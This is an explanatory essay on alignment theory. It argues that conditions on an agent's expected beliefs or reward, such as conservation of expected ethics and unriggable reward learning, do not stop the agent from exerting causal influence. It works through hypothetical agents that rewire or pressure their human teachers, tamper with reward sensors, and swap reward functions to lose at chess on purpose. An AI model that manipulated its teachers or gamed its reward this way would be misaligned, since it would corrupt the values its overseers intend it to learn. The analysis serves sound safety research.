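# Why constraints on an agent's expectations fail to constrain its causal influence

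## What is the difference between constraining what an agent expects and constraining what it causes?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Much of its theory treats such a system as an agent that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, and looks for limits that would make the agent safe. Some of these limits are expectation constraints, which are conditions on probability-weighted averages. For instance, a designer might require that the average result of an agent's learning about human values be the same whatever the agent does. Other limits restrict causation, meaning which parts of the world the agent's actions change and how those actions earn reward. The two kinds of limit are easy to confuse because an agent that has no effect on a quantity cannot shift its average either. But an agent can change every outcome that goes into an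 average while leaving the average unchanged.

### Agents, policies and expectations

Decision theory describes a choice by the acts open to the agent, the possible states of the world, and the consequence of each act in each state. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) uses an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth. Breaking it straight into the bowl makes a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no omelette if it is bad. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the other five but leaves a saucer to wash.

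The agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each consequence and compares the expected utilities of its actions. The expectation of a quantity is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the egg is good with probability 0.8. The cook assigns the bowl a utility of 6 if the egg is good and 0 if it is bad, and the saucer a utility of 5.5 if the egg is good and 4.5 if it is bad. The expected utility is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8 for the bowl and 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 5.3 for the saucer, so an agent that maximises expected utility chooses the saucer.

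An agent usually observes something before it acts, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it has observed, such as "run the sprinkler when it is dry and leave it off when it rains". *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines a policy as optimal when it maximises expected utility. Expected utility is an average, so an agent with an optimal policy is indifferent to any change in the world that leaves that average the same.

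### Observing and intervening

In a causal graph, points represent variables and arrows represent direct causal influences, and the arrows never form a loop. *Causality: a brief introduction* (Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lawn, with an arrow from the sprinkler to the colour of the grass. The sprinkler is on with probability 0.3. The grass turns green with probability 1 if the sprinkler is on and 0.3 if it is off, so the probability that the grass is green is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51.

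Someone who sees green grass should raise the probability that the sprinkler was on from 0.3 to 0.3/0.51, or about 0.59. If they had painted the grass green themselves, its color would tell them nothing about the sprinkler, and the probability would stay at 0.3. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation do(X = x) represents this second case, an intervention in which something outside the system sets X to x, overriding whatever normally determines X, while every other mechanism keeps working as before. So P(sprinkler on | grass green) is about 0.59 and P(sprinkler on | do(grass green)) is 0.3. Calculating the second number requires knowing the causal direction, which even a complete table of how often each combination of sprinkler and grass occurs doesn't provide, because the same table fits a world in which the grass controls the sprinkler.

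Observing X and intervening on X can also give different results when X is a cause. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts the health of sailors who happened to eat fruit with the health of a crew in which everyone must eat it. If fitter sailors are the ones who choose fruit, the first group's health overstates the benefit of eating it.

A third kind of question is about what would have happened in a single case. If the sprinkler was on and the grass is green, would the grass have been green with the sprinkler off? *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls the three regimes seeing, doing and imagining. Imagining requires a structural causal model, in which all chance comes from background variables and every other variable is a fixed function of its causes and the background variables. Suppose rain is the background variable, the sprinkler runs exactly when there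 is no rain, and grass turns green only with rain or the sprinkler. The running sprinkler then implies that there was no rain, so if the sprinkler had been off that same day, the grass would not have been green.

In such a model, an agent causally influences a variable if, in at least some circumstances, the variable would have been different had the agent acted differently.

### Conservation of expected evidence

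A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for a hypothesis, its prior, and updates it on evidence to get a posterior. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) gave that name to the principle that the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, equals the prior. This follows from probability theory, and the derivation takes two lines for a hypothesis H and evidence E that may or may not turn up.

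P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The right-hand side of the second line is the expected posterior. In the lawn example, green grass has a 51% chance and raises the probability of "the sprinkler was on" to 0.59. Grass that is not green has a 49% chance and lowers it to 0. The weighted average is 0.3, which is the prior. So a Bayesian agent cannot devise an inquiry that it expects, on average, to raise its confidence in a fixed proposition.

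This is a weaker safeguard against manipulating evidence than it sounds. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, point out that Bayes's rule restricts only the expectation of the posteriors, not their spread. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both start with a probability of guilt of 0.3. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, but the judge knows how the investigation was designed, and the prosecutor must report the full result honestly. With no investigation, the judge never convicts. With a fully revealing one, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. An incriminating result then appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 and raises the judge's probability of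 guilt to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, just enough to convict. Any other result lowers it to 0. The average posterior is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which equals the prior as required, yet the judge convicts 60% of the time, twice as often as with a fully revealing investigation.

The law also applies only to an agent's expectation of its own beliefs, calculated with its own probabilities. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* examines what happens when one agent forecasts the beliefs of another who started from a different prior. For example, a lawyer who is 90% sure of guilt expects a perfectly revealing investigation to raise the judge's probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.9 on average. The law still allows evidence to move beliefs toward the truth on average. In an example from *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a hypothesis with a prior of 0.50 has an expected posterior of 0.60 if it is true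 and 0.40 if it is false, which average to the prior.

The law applies to one policy at a time. A gardener who runs the sprinkler at random assigns green grass a probability of 0.51, and one who has resolved to turn it on assigns it a probability of 1. Under each policy, the average posterior equals that policy's prior, but the theorem doesn't make the priors equal across policies. Anyone who wants an agent's expected beliefs to be the same whatever it does must impose that separately. Even that may not constrain what the agent causes. Armstrong (2016) noted in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* that an AI could obey a similar rule for learning values while rewiring the people it learns from.

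### Three conditions on a variable

Let R be any variable that an agent might affect, such as a sum of money, a person's belief, or the reward function that a learning system ends up with. Let u be one setting of all the background variables, and let R<sub>π</sub>(u) be the value R takes in that setting when the agent follows policy π. A designer could require any of the following, listed from weakest to strongest.

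- Equal expectation: the average of R<sub>π</sub> is the same for every policy.
- Equal distribution: each possible value of R has the same probability under every policy.
- Equal outcomes: in every case u that could occur, R<sub>π</sub>(u) is the same for every policy.

Outcomes that are always equal have the same distribution, and outcomes with the same distribution have the same expectation. Neither converse holds, as a fair coin U that lands 0 or 1 shows.

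| What the policy makes R | R if U = 0 | R if U = 1 | Average of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| R = 10U | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| R = U | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| R = 1 − U | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Replacing a sure 5 with an even gamble on 0 or 10 changes the distribution of R but not its average. An agent whose utility is R is indifferent between the two policies, since both give 5, but an agent whose utility is R squared prefers the gamble, which gives an expected utility of 50 rather than 25. The prosecutor's payoff is also nonlinear. It jumps at a threshold in the judge's belief, so he gains from spreading out the judge's posteriors even though he cannot change their average.

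Replacing R = U by R = 1 − U leaves the distribution unchanged but reverses every outcome. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) describes a model of this form in which the probabilities for Y are the same whether one sets X to 0 or to 1, so no experiment reveals any effect of X on Y. Yet in every case Y would have been different had X been different. Heckerman and Shachter make the same point with a bet on a coin toss. The chance of winning is one half whether the bettor says heads or tails, but for any given toss the choice of bet determines who wins. They call a variable unresponsive to a decision when, in each case, it would have the same value whatever the decision. They prove that unresponsiveness implies statistical independence from the decision, but not the reverse.

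The coin hides an individual-level effect, which is a change in what happens in one particular case. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, show why such effects might matter to a patient. In a randomised trial, 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing to anybody, or it may save 10% of the population and kill a different 10%. The average effect is zero either way, so the trial cannot distinguish the two possibilities.

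They then consider a case where everyone survives when people choose for themselves whether to take the drug. Since the trial shows that there was harm to avoid, the choice must make a difference to some people, which rules out the hypothesis that the drug does nothing. Similarly, a bettor who cannot see the coin wins half the time under any policy, but one who peeks can win every time. Equal distribution may thus hold for an agent that knows little and fail once the same agent observes more. With equal outcomes, R is the same under every act in every case, so no amount of information helps the agent steer it.

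The drawback is that equal outcomes are hard to verify. Ibeling and Icard prove that, outside a topologically negligible set of causal models, experimental data do not determine counterfactual probabilities, and that data cannot confirm any general assumption that would make up for this. Combining experimental data with other sources sometimes helps. In a second example from Mueller and Pearl, a trial finds the same survival rates for men and women, 49% with a drug and 21% without. Adding a survey of what patients chose and how they fared makes it possible to calculate exact figures. The drug saves 28% of women and harms none, whereas it saves 49% of men and kills 21%. In general, such data give only bounds. Designers of an artificial agent may be better placed than doctors, because the causal relationships often follow from their own design choices, as Everitt and colleagues remark.

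### Ability, incentive and side effect

The three conditions describe what an agent's policy can do to R. Whether the agent has a reason to do it is a separate matter. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in an essay on incentives, imagine a Mr Jones who wants a green lawn. He would gain from controlling the weather, but his sprinkler has no effect on it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) accordingly reserves the term "incentive to control" for variables the agent can actually influence, on the ground that incentives ought to predict behaviour. An incentive in this sense needs both ability and usefulness. (Causal influence diagrams, which mark decisions and utilities on a causal graph, make the idea exact.)

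Agents just as often have the ability to influence something without an incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts also shift the user's opinions, and a user in a more emotional state may be easier to predict, so the system has both the ability and an incentive to change opinions. If the designers instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original, uninfluenced user would make, changing the user's opinions no longer earns reward, which removes the incentive. But the posts it shows may still change opinions as a side effect. This influence can be systematic, since every optimal policy might push opinions the same way. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) likewise distinguishes an agent that does not intend to affect some part of the world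 from one that tries to leave it alone or to hold it constant.

An agent cannot influence R if R turns out the same whichever action it takes. If only the expected value of R is the same across actions, the agent can still influence R. The constraint at most removes a reason to do so, and does this reliably only when the agent's utility increases linearly with R. Several alignment proposals nevertheless rely on conditions about averages or probabilities. These proposals include unbiased learning of human values, calibrated forecasts, and utilities balanced so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not its off switch is pressed. Can an agent satisfy such a condition exactly and still exercise the influence its designers hoped to rule out? If so, do conditions stated in causal terms rule it out?

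## Why can an agent that learns values without bias still tamper with its teachers?

Nobody knows how to write human values as code, so some researchers propose that an AI start out uncertain about which utility function is correct and learn it from people's answers, behaviour or feedback. But such an agent already has preferences while it learns, and what it learns will determine what it does later. It may therefore use its current values to steer the process that sets its future ones, which Armstrong (2015) called motivated value selection in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. It could choose which people to question, or wait until they are tired. In more extreme cases, it could threaten them, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers it wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning from human feedback,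 a common way to train current models, may reward them for manipulating users.

### Cake or death

Armstrong's main example first appeared in the blog post *Cake, or death!* An agent thinks it equally likely that only cakes have value and that only deaths do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer without penalty which view is right, and it will believe the answer.

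Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its present values, which make a cake worth 0.5 and three deaths worth 1.5. Asking leads to the cake half the time and the deaths half the time, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. An agent that doesn't ask causes three deaths, worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. The remedy is to judge each possible world by the values that are probably correct in that world. The agent then chooses the action a that maximises

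Σ<sub>w</sub> P(w | e, a) × Σ<sub>u</sub> P(C(u) | w) × u(w)

Here w ranges over possible worlds, e is the evidence so far, and C(u) is the statement that u is the correct utility function. The cake is now worth 1 in the world where the programmer says "cake", and the deaths are worth 3 in the world where the programmer says "death". Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

A second problem remains after this fix. Suppose the agent works out in advance that the programmer will say "cake". Asking is now worth only 1, so the agent keeps quiet, which leaves its credences at 50–50 and makes the three deaths worth 1.5. If its options were instead three cakes or one death, it would give up some utility to have the programmer confirm the answer. Both happen because the agent's credences change when it hears the answer but not when it learns what the answer will be.

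For ordinary facts, conservation of expected evidence rules this out. Armstrong proposed to impose the same rule on values and called it conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u and every action a,

E[P(C(u)) after a] = P(C(u))

An agent that knows the programmer will say "cake" must therefore value cake already. If it instead considers both answers equally likely, it can still learn, because an honest answer may move its credence from 0.5 to 0 or 1. This is the equal-expectation condition from the previous section, applied to the agent's credences.

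### Five ways to obey the rule

Armstrong's 2016 post describes an agent that considers utility functions v and w equally likely and updates on people's answers. It lists five things the agent could do without breaking the rule against bias: not ask, ask casually, ask emphatically, build a robot that rewires people at random to answer one way or the other, or build a robot that predicts each person's answer and rewires them to give the opposite one.

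To compare these, let R be the answer a person would give once the agent has finished, counting v as 1 and w as 0. We assume that emphasis doesn't sway anyone, and the baseline is leaving the person alone.

| What the agent does | R for a person who favoured v | R for a person who favoured w | Average of R | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't ask | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | All three |
| Asks casually | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | All three |
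| Asks emphatically | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | All three |
| Rewires at random | 1 or 0, by coin flip | 1 or 0, by coin flip | 0.5 | Equal expectation, equal distribution |
| Rewires to the opposite | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Equal expectation, equal distribution |

Only the equal outcomes condition separates the robots from the harmless options. Tightening the rule on the agent's own credences, so that they must have the same distribution under every option, would make matters worse. Silence leaves the credence in v at 0.5, while every other option sends it to 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the tighter rule would distinguish silence from honest asking but not honest asking from rewiring.

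Recent proposals have the same flaw. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far an AI system shifts a person's preferences, measured as the distance between the expected preferences under the system's policy and under a baseline policy. If a system flipped a coin to decide which of two opposing views to push an undecided person firmly into, the person's expected preferences would not change, and the measured distance would be zero.

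### Why tampering pays

The rule permits the robots, but an agent also needs a reason to build one. It has a reason if it gets to act after it has learned. Suppose again that v and w are equally likely. The agent can hedge, which yields 0.6 whichever is correct, or specialise, which yields 1 under the right utility function and 0 under the wrong one. If its credence in v is p, then specialising in v is worth p, specialising in w is worth 1 − p, and its best option is worth

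V(p) = max(p, 1 − p, 0.6)

At p = 0.5 the agent hedges and expects 0.6, while at p = 0 or p = 1 it specialises and expects 1. Anything that moves its credence from 0.5 to either 0 or 1 is therefore worth 0.4 to it.

The same holds beyond this example because V is the maximum of several straight lines, which makes it convex. For a convex function, the average of the values is never less than the value at the average. Conservation of expected ethics fixes the average credence at 0.5, so spreading the credences out never lowers the agent's expected utility, and raises it when the new credences might change what the agent does. Moving to 0.45 or 0.55 gains nothing because the hedge is still the best option, while moving to 0.3 or 0.7 raises expected utility to 0.7.

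This calculation gives certainty the same value whatever its source. Rewiring the teacher by coin flip is worth 0.4, the same as an honest answer, so the agent takes whichever option carries the smaller penalty. If the penalty is 0.05 for asking and 0.03 for building the robot, it builds the robot. If nobody is willing to answer, it will give up anything up to 0.4 to rewire the teachers. By the values people held before the agent interfered, honest asking yields 1, hedging 0.6, random rewiring 0.5 on average, and rewiring to the opposite 0, so an agent that learned nothing and hedged would have served the teachers better than one that rewired them.

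This is a distorted version of a sound result. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) cites I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information cannot lower expected utility, and proves a counterpart for agents that refine their own values. The classic theorems assume that the agent's act doesn't affect which state of the world obtains. An agent that rewires its teacher violates that assumption, because it produces the answer it then learns from. London and Mohseni also mean a process that makes what the agent already endorses more precise, which a coin flip doesn't do. The formula in the cake example still counts the result as a gain for the agent.

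A designer who gives the agent a better hedge can weaken its incentive to seek some information but strengthen its incentive to seek other information. Raising the hedge's yield from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the value of full certainty at p = 0.5 from 0.4 to 0.1. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) shows that one agent values information more than another, whatever the prior, if the first agent's value function minus the second's is convex. That condition fails here, and the ranking can reverse. At p = 0.9, an even chance of moving to 0.8 or 1 is worth nothing to the agent with the poor hedge and 0.05 to the agent with the good one.

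### Steering with truthful evidence

An agent can exploit a fixed average without changing how anyone reasons. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor uses truthful evidence to get 60% of defendants convicted when only 30% are guilty.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a suitable investigation can produce any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior. The prosecutor's best choice of spread depends on the shape of his payoff. Because his payoff jumps at the threshold for conviction, a partly revealing investigation serves him best. If his payoff were concave in the judge's belief, he would do best to disclose nothing, and if it were convex, he would do best to disclose everything.

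A value-learning agent acts as both the prosecutor, who chooses what to investigate, and the judge, who acts on the findings. The value it expects to achieve, V, is a convex function of its beliefs, so it wants to learn as much as it can. That would be reassuring if it could only investigate. But unlike the prosecutor, who cannot change who is guilty, an agent with a rewiring robot can make itself certain by changing what its teachers will say.

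### A design built on the rule

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, designed an agent around a version of conservation of expected ethics. Their agent treats reward as evidence about the correct utility function, and wireheading means tampering with the sensor that reports this reward. In their chess example, two candidate utility functions both assign 0 to a neutral position, but u<sub>1</sub> assigns −1 to a lost game and u<sub>2</sub> assigns 1. The true function is u<sub>1</sub>, and the agent initially gives it a probability of 2/3. Without any constraint, the agent loses on purpose and fixes the sensor at 1. Since only u<sub>2</sub> predicts a reward of 1 for losing, the agent becomes certain of u<sub>2</sub> and values the loss at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position.

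For each possible reward, the constraint compares the agent's forecast of how likely the sensor is to show it with the probability implied by the agent's credences over utility functions. The agent may take an action only if the two probabilities agree in every state that could result. It may not lose with the sensor stuck at 1, because it would forecast a 1 with certainty while its credences imply a probability of 1/3. Everitt and Hutter prove that all permitted actions conserve expected ethics, and that an agent limited to them values losing at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position. In their toy simulation with 20 states, a reward-maximising agent always chose a state whose sensor was stuck at the highest reading. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with a working sensor.

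Some tampering still satisfies the constraint. If u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> were equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would be allowed even in a lost game, because each reading would be as probable as before. The agent would then learn the opposite of the truth, as it does with Armstrong's second robot. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that the constraint admits some delusions, but argue that the agent has no incentive to choose them. This is correct in their model, because the agent acts once and then receives one reward. It commits to an action before it learns anything, so its expected utility is linear in its credences, and it can't gain by changing them when their average is fixed. An agent that acts again after learning has a convex V, and would accept an inverted sensor if that were the easiest way to become certain. Everitt and Hutter expect tampering to take effort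 that an agent without an incentive won't spend, and leave the extension to sequences of actions as an open question.

### Trusting a future self

Ryan Carey commented under Armstrong's post that philosophers already had a name for roughly this condition, Weak Desire Reflection. The term comes from Arntzenius's *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory* (2007). Bas van Fraassen had proposed that a rational person's credence in a proposition should equal the expected value of her later credence. Arntzenius's Desire Reflection applies the same requirement to how desirable she finds an option. Someone who violates it might pay 10 cents today to change an order for the day after tomorrow from orange juice to coffee, knowing that tomorrow she will pay another 10 cents to change it back. The weak version requires only that conditioning on evidence does not by itself cause such foreseeable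 reversals.

Arntzenius imagines a friend who starts with your beliefs and utilities, then learns more, and may tell you how to act but nothing else. He argues that you should take the friend's advice, and by the same reasoning you should trust a future self who differs from you only in being better informed. This is a good argument for conserving expected ethics when the agent doesn't tamper with its teachers, but it gives no reason to trust a future self who learned from rewired teachers.

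Weak Desire Reflection also doesn't remove the gain from tampering. Specialising in v is worth 0.5 before the coin flip, and its expected worth afterwards is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The hedge is worth 0.6 both before and after. Each option keeps its expected worth, as the principle requires, but the agent can choose after seeing the flip, which raises its expected utility from 0.6 to 1.

### Can the agent discount an answer it forced?

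A participant in the 2016 discussion *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* objected that a sensible agent should ignore an answer that it wired into someone. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot tries to serve a human's reward function while inferring what it is. In the usual Bayesian model, people's preferences exist before the agent's first action and cause what people say. If the agent recognises that it forced an utterance, it learns nothing from it, and if it doesn't recognise its influence, it has no reason to exert it. On this view, manipulation appears only when designers dictate how the agent updates on answers, or when the values depend causally on its actions.

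The reply was that most proposals violate these assumptions, and that a bad model of people can produce the same behaviour. For instance, an agent that models humans as perfectly rational would conclude that someone who reports being happy at gunpoint enjoys the threat. The objection seems right about a well-specified Bayesian agent. The robots tempt an agent for which a person's answer determines what is correct, however the answer came about. The dispute is over how many real designs would work that way.

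The same reply mentions a stricter rule that random rewiring would break. Armstrong had introduced it in 2015 to deal with statements that mix facts and values. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, cakes or deaths, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the right value is the harder one, it will make one item and get 1, so it would rather not hear this. Yet hearing it leaves the average credence in cake at 0.5. What changes is the credence in cake given that cake is easy, which falls from 0.5 to 0. Armstrong therefore required conservation to hold conditional on any fact h:

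E[P(C(u) | h) after a] = P(C(u) | h)

Let h be the fact that a person, left alone, would say v. Given h, the expected credence in v becomes 1 if a robot asks an honest question, 0.5 if it rewires the person at random, and 0 if it rewires the person to say the opposite. A rule that allows the question must therefore exclude both robots that rewire the person. If h can specify every background fact, the rule amounts to requiring equal outcomes. Armstrong didn't know how to design an agent that satisfies this rule, and suspected that the rule might be too strong to be useful.

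After the post on the five options, Armstrong divided value learning into three aims. The agent should want to learn, its learning should be unbiased, and learning should not lead it to harm the world. Conservation of expected ethics is exactly the second aim. An agent that flips a coin and rewires its teachers wants to learn and learns without bias, but fails the third aim. Armstrong suggested that a confined question-answering system might achieve all three if it tried to learn what people would have valued in a world where it never existed. Its confinement would make it safe, and it could not bias its learning because its actions have no effect on that world. In the terms of *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), such learning would be uninfluenceable, whereas conservation of expected ethics requires only that learning be unriggable.

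## When is learning a reward function beyond the agent's influence?

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg studied agents that learn a reward function online, meaning while they are already pursuing it. They define two conditions on the learning process. It is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the expected result of learning, which is close to conservation of expected ethics. It is uninfluenceable if learning amounts to discovering facts about the environment that the agent's actions do not affect.

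### The definitions

The agent takes n actions and makes an observation after each one. A complete history, h<sub>n</sub> = a<sub>1</sub>o<sub>1</sub>…a<sub>n</sub>o<sub>n</sub>, records all of these actions and observations. An environment μ determines the probability of each observation, given the history so far and the latest action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it has a prior ξ over the possible ones. A reward function R assigns a number to each complete history. A reward-function learning process ρ assigns a probability to each candidate reward function after each complete history, written P(R | h<sub>n</sub>, ρ).

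This definition covers things that few people would call learning, such as an agent that writes down a reward function and then adopts it. The difference between these cases and ordinary learning can be hard to see. *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), Armstrong's summary of the paper, gives the example of a coin lying on a rock, which you can visit for a few minutes in an hour. To estimate how likely the coin is to show heads in two hours, you might start at one half and update on your last look. But you can also turn the coin over during the visit, and the same prior and updating rule still apply.

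Reward functions can be averaged like numbers, since ½R + ½R′ simply gives each history the mean of the two rewards. The average reward function after a complete history is

e<sub>ρ</sub>(h<sub>n</sub>) = Σ<sub>R</sub> P(R | h<sub>n</sub>, ρ) × R

The process is unriggable if, from any point h<sub>m</sub> in the history, the following sum is the same for every policy π:

Σ<sub>h<sub>n</sub></sub> P(h<sub>n</sub> | h<sub>m</sub>, π, ξ) × e<sub>ρ</sub>(h<sub>n</sub>)

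If some policy changes the sum, the process is riggable.

The process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions on the basis of the environment alone, and that reproduces ρ once the agent has updated its beliefs about the environment:

P(R | h<sub>n</sub>, ρ) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h<sub>n</sub>, ξ)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. By conservation of expected evidence, the agent's average posterior for each environment equals its current probability for that environment. This probability is the same for all policies because the policy does not affect which environment the agent is in. The expected reward function is therefore the same for all policies too.

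An agent of this kind maximises the reward it expects under whichever reward function it ends up with:

V(π) = Σ<sub>h<sub>n</sub></sub> P(h<sub>n</sub> | π, ξ) × Σ<sub>R</sub> P(R | h<sub>n</sub>, ρ) × R(h<sub>n</sub>)

The inner sum is the reward that e<sub>ρ</sub>(h<sub>n</sub>) gives to h<sub>n</sub>. Two learning processes with the same e<sub>ρ</sub> therefore lead to the same behaviour, even if they differ in other ways.

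### A child asks for career advice

A child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor. It asks one parent, who gives a definite answer, and adopts that answer as its reward function. Being a banker is easier, so the banker reward function R<sub>B</sub> gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function R<sub>D</sub> gives 1, whichever parent the child asks. There are four possible environments, such as BD, in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".

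The learning process is the same throughout, but whether it is riggable depends on what the child believes about its parents.

| The child's prior | Chance of R<sub>B</sub> if it asks the mother | Chance of R<sub>B</sub> if it asks the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB or DD, ½ each | ½ | ½ | Uninfluenceable |
| BB, BD, DB or DD, ¼ each | ½ | ½ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| BD for certain | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

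If the child is certain of BD, where its parents disagree, it chooses its own career by choosing which parent to ask. If it knows that its parents agree, asking can only reveal what they agree on, and the rule η simply assigns R<sub>B</sub> in BB and R<sub>D</sub> in DD.

With four equally likely environments, the chances again show no sign of influence, but no rule η exists. Suppose one did. When the mother says "banker", BB and BD become equally likely and the child is certain of R<sub>B</sub>. The average of P(R<sub>B</sub> | η, BB) and P(R<sub>B</sub> | η, BD) must then be 1, and since neither can exceed 1, both are 1. When the father says "doctor", BD and DD become equally likely and the child is certain of R<sub>D</sub>. By the same reasoning, P(R<sub>D</sub> | η, BD) is 1, so P(R<sub>B</sub> | η, BD) is 0. This contradicts the earlier value of 1, so no such η exists and the process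 is influenceable.

The contradiction arises in BD because the child's choice decides its career there. In DB the choice has the opposite effect, and the two effects cancel in the average. Ryan Carey, commenting under Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), guessed that unriggability corresponds to a zero average treatment effect and uninfluenceability to a zero individual treatment effect. His guess fits this example, but it holds in general only if the environments in the agent's model are the real ones, as the chess example below shows.

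The cancellation also depends on what the child doesn't know. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) describes a case where the child finds a parent's diary before asking either parent. Suppose the diary raises the chance that the mother will answer "banker" to 0.9 but reveals nothing about the father. Asking her is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 and asking him is worth 5.5, so the child asks the mother because of what she is likely to say. Unriggability must hold at every point in the history, so a process that lets the child find such a diary was never unriggable. A designer relying on the condition must therefore know in advance everything the agent might come across.

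### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent is about to play chess, and a fair coin decides its side. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and receives the reward function W, which equals 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and receives B, which is 1 − W. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. If it does, it will play white with B or black with W.

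W has a probability of ½ whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning. If it wins 60% of the games it tries to win and can always lose on purpose, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.6 to 1.

The robots that rewired teachers in the previous section helped the agent by making it certain of its reward function. Here, the agent will be certain either way. It gains by changing which reward function goes with which side of the board, which leaves the average over reward functions unchanged. This swap would violate Armstrong's stricter rule, which requires conservation conditional on any fact, because the probability of W given heads falls from 1 to 0.

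### A model that makes the cheating agent pass

Uninfluenceable processes are always unriggable, and Theorem 4 of the 2020 paper provides a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can construct a new set of environments, a new prior and a new learning process that is uninfluenceable. The new prior gives every observation the same probability as before, and the new process has the same average reward function after every history. The new set can always be the set of all deterministic environments, each of which specifies an observation for every sequence of actions the agent might take. There are therefore usually far more environments than histories, which leaves plenty of freedom in assigning reward functions to the environments.

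For the child with four equally likely environments, the construction assigns these reward functions:

- BB: (3/2)R<sub>B</sub> − ½R<sub>D</sub>
- DD: (3/2)R<sub>D</sub> − ½R<sub>B</sub>
- BD and DB: ½R<sub>B</sub> + ½R<sub>D</sub>

If the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in BB or BD, and the average of their reward functions is R<sub>B</sub>. The same holds for the other three histories. The assignment isn't unique, since 2R<sub>B</sub> in BB, 2R<sub>D</sub> in DD and zero in the other two gives the same averages. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* has a more intuitive version, in which a ghost with its own opinion about the career possesses whichever parent the child asks. Every history has the same probability as before, but the answer now depends on a single fact that the child can't affect. Reading the ghost's diary would be harmless too, because it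 would change the expected answers of both parents equally.

The chess game is a good test of what the designer has gained from this, because the process there is unriggable and yet the agent cheats. To apply the construction, we make the coin's result depend on whether the agent swaps. Each environment then specifies two results, one without the swap and one with it, and all four combinations are equally likely.

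| Coin without the swap, coin with the swap | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Heads, heads (HH) | (W + B)/2 |
| Tails, tails (TT) | (W + B)/2 |
| Heads, tails (HT) | 3W/2 − B/2 |
| Tails, heads (TH) | 3B/2 − W/2 |

An agent that doesn't swap and sees heads is in HH or HT, whose reward functions average to W. If it sees tails, it is in TH or TT, which average to B. An agent that swaps and sees heads is in HH or TH, which average to B, and one that swaps and sees tails is in HT or TT, which average to W. These match the original results, but the process is now formally uninfluenceable because the coin is still fair under either action and each environment has its own fixed reward function.

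The agent still cheats. Suppose it swaps, sees heads and loses with white. It receives ½ if it is in HH and 3/2 if it is in TH, or 1 on average. If it had not swapped and had tried to win, it would have expected 0.6, as before.

In the real game the coin doesn't respond to the swap, so HT and TH are impossible. In HH and TT the assigned reward is ½ whatever happens on the board, because W + B always equals 1. So the agent's only reason to swap and lose comes from two environments that cannot exist. If it knew how the coin really worked, it would be indifferent to the swap and to the game under these reward functions. A causal model can match the agent's expectations without being true, and the definition of uninfluenceability offers protection only when the model is true.

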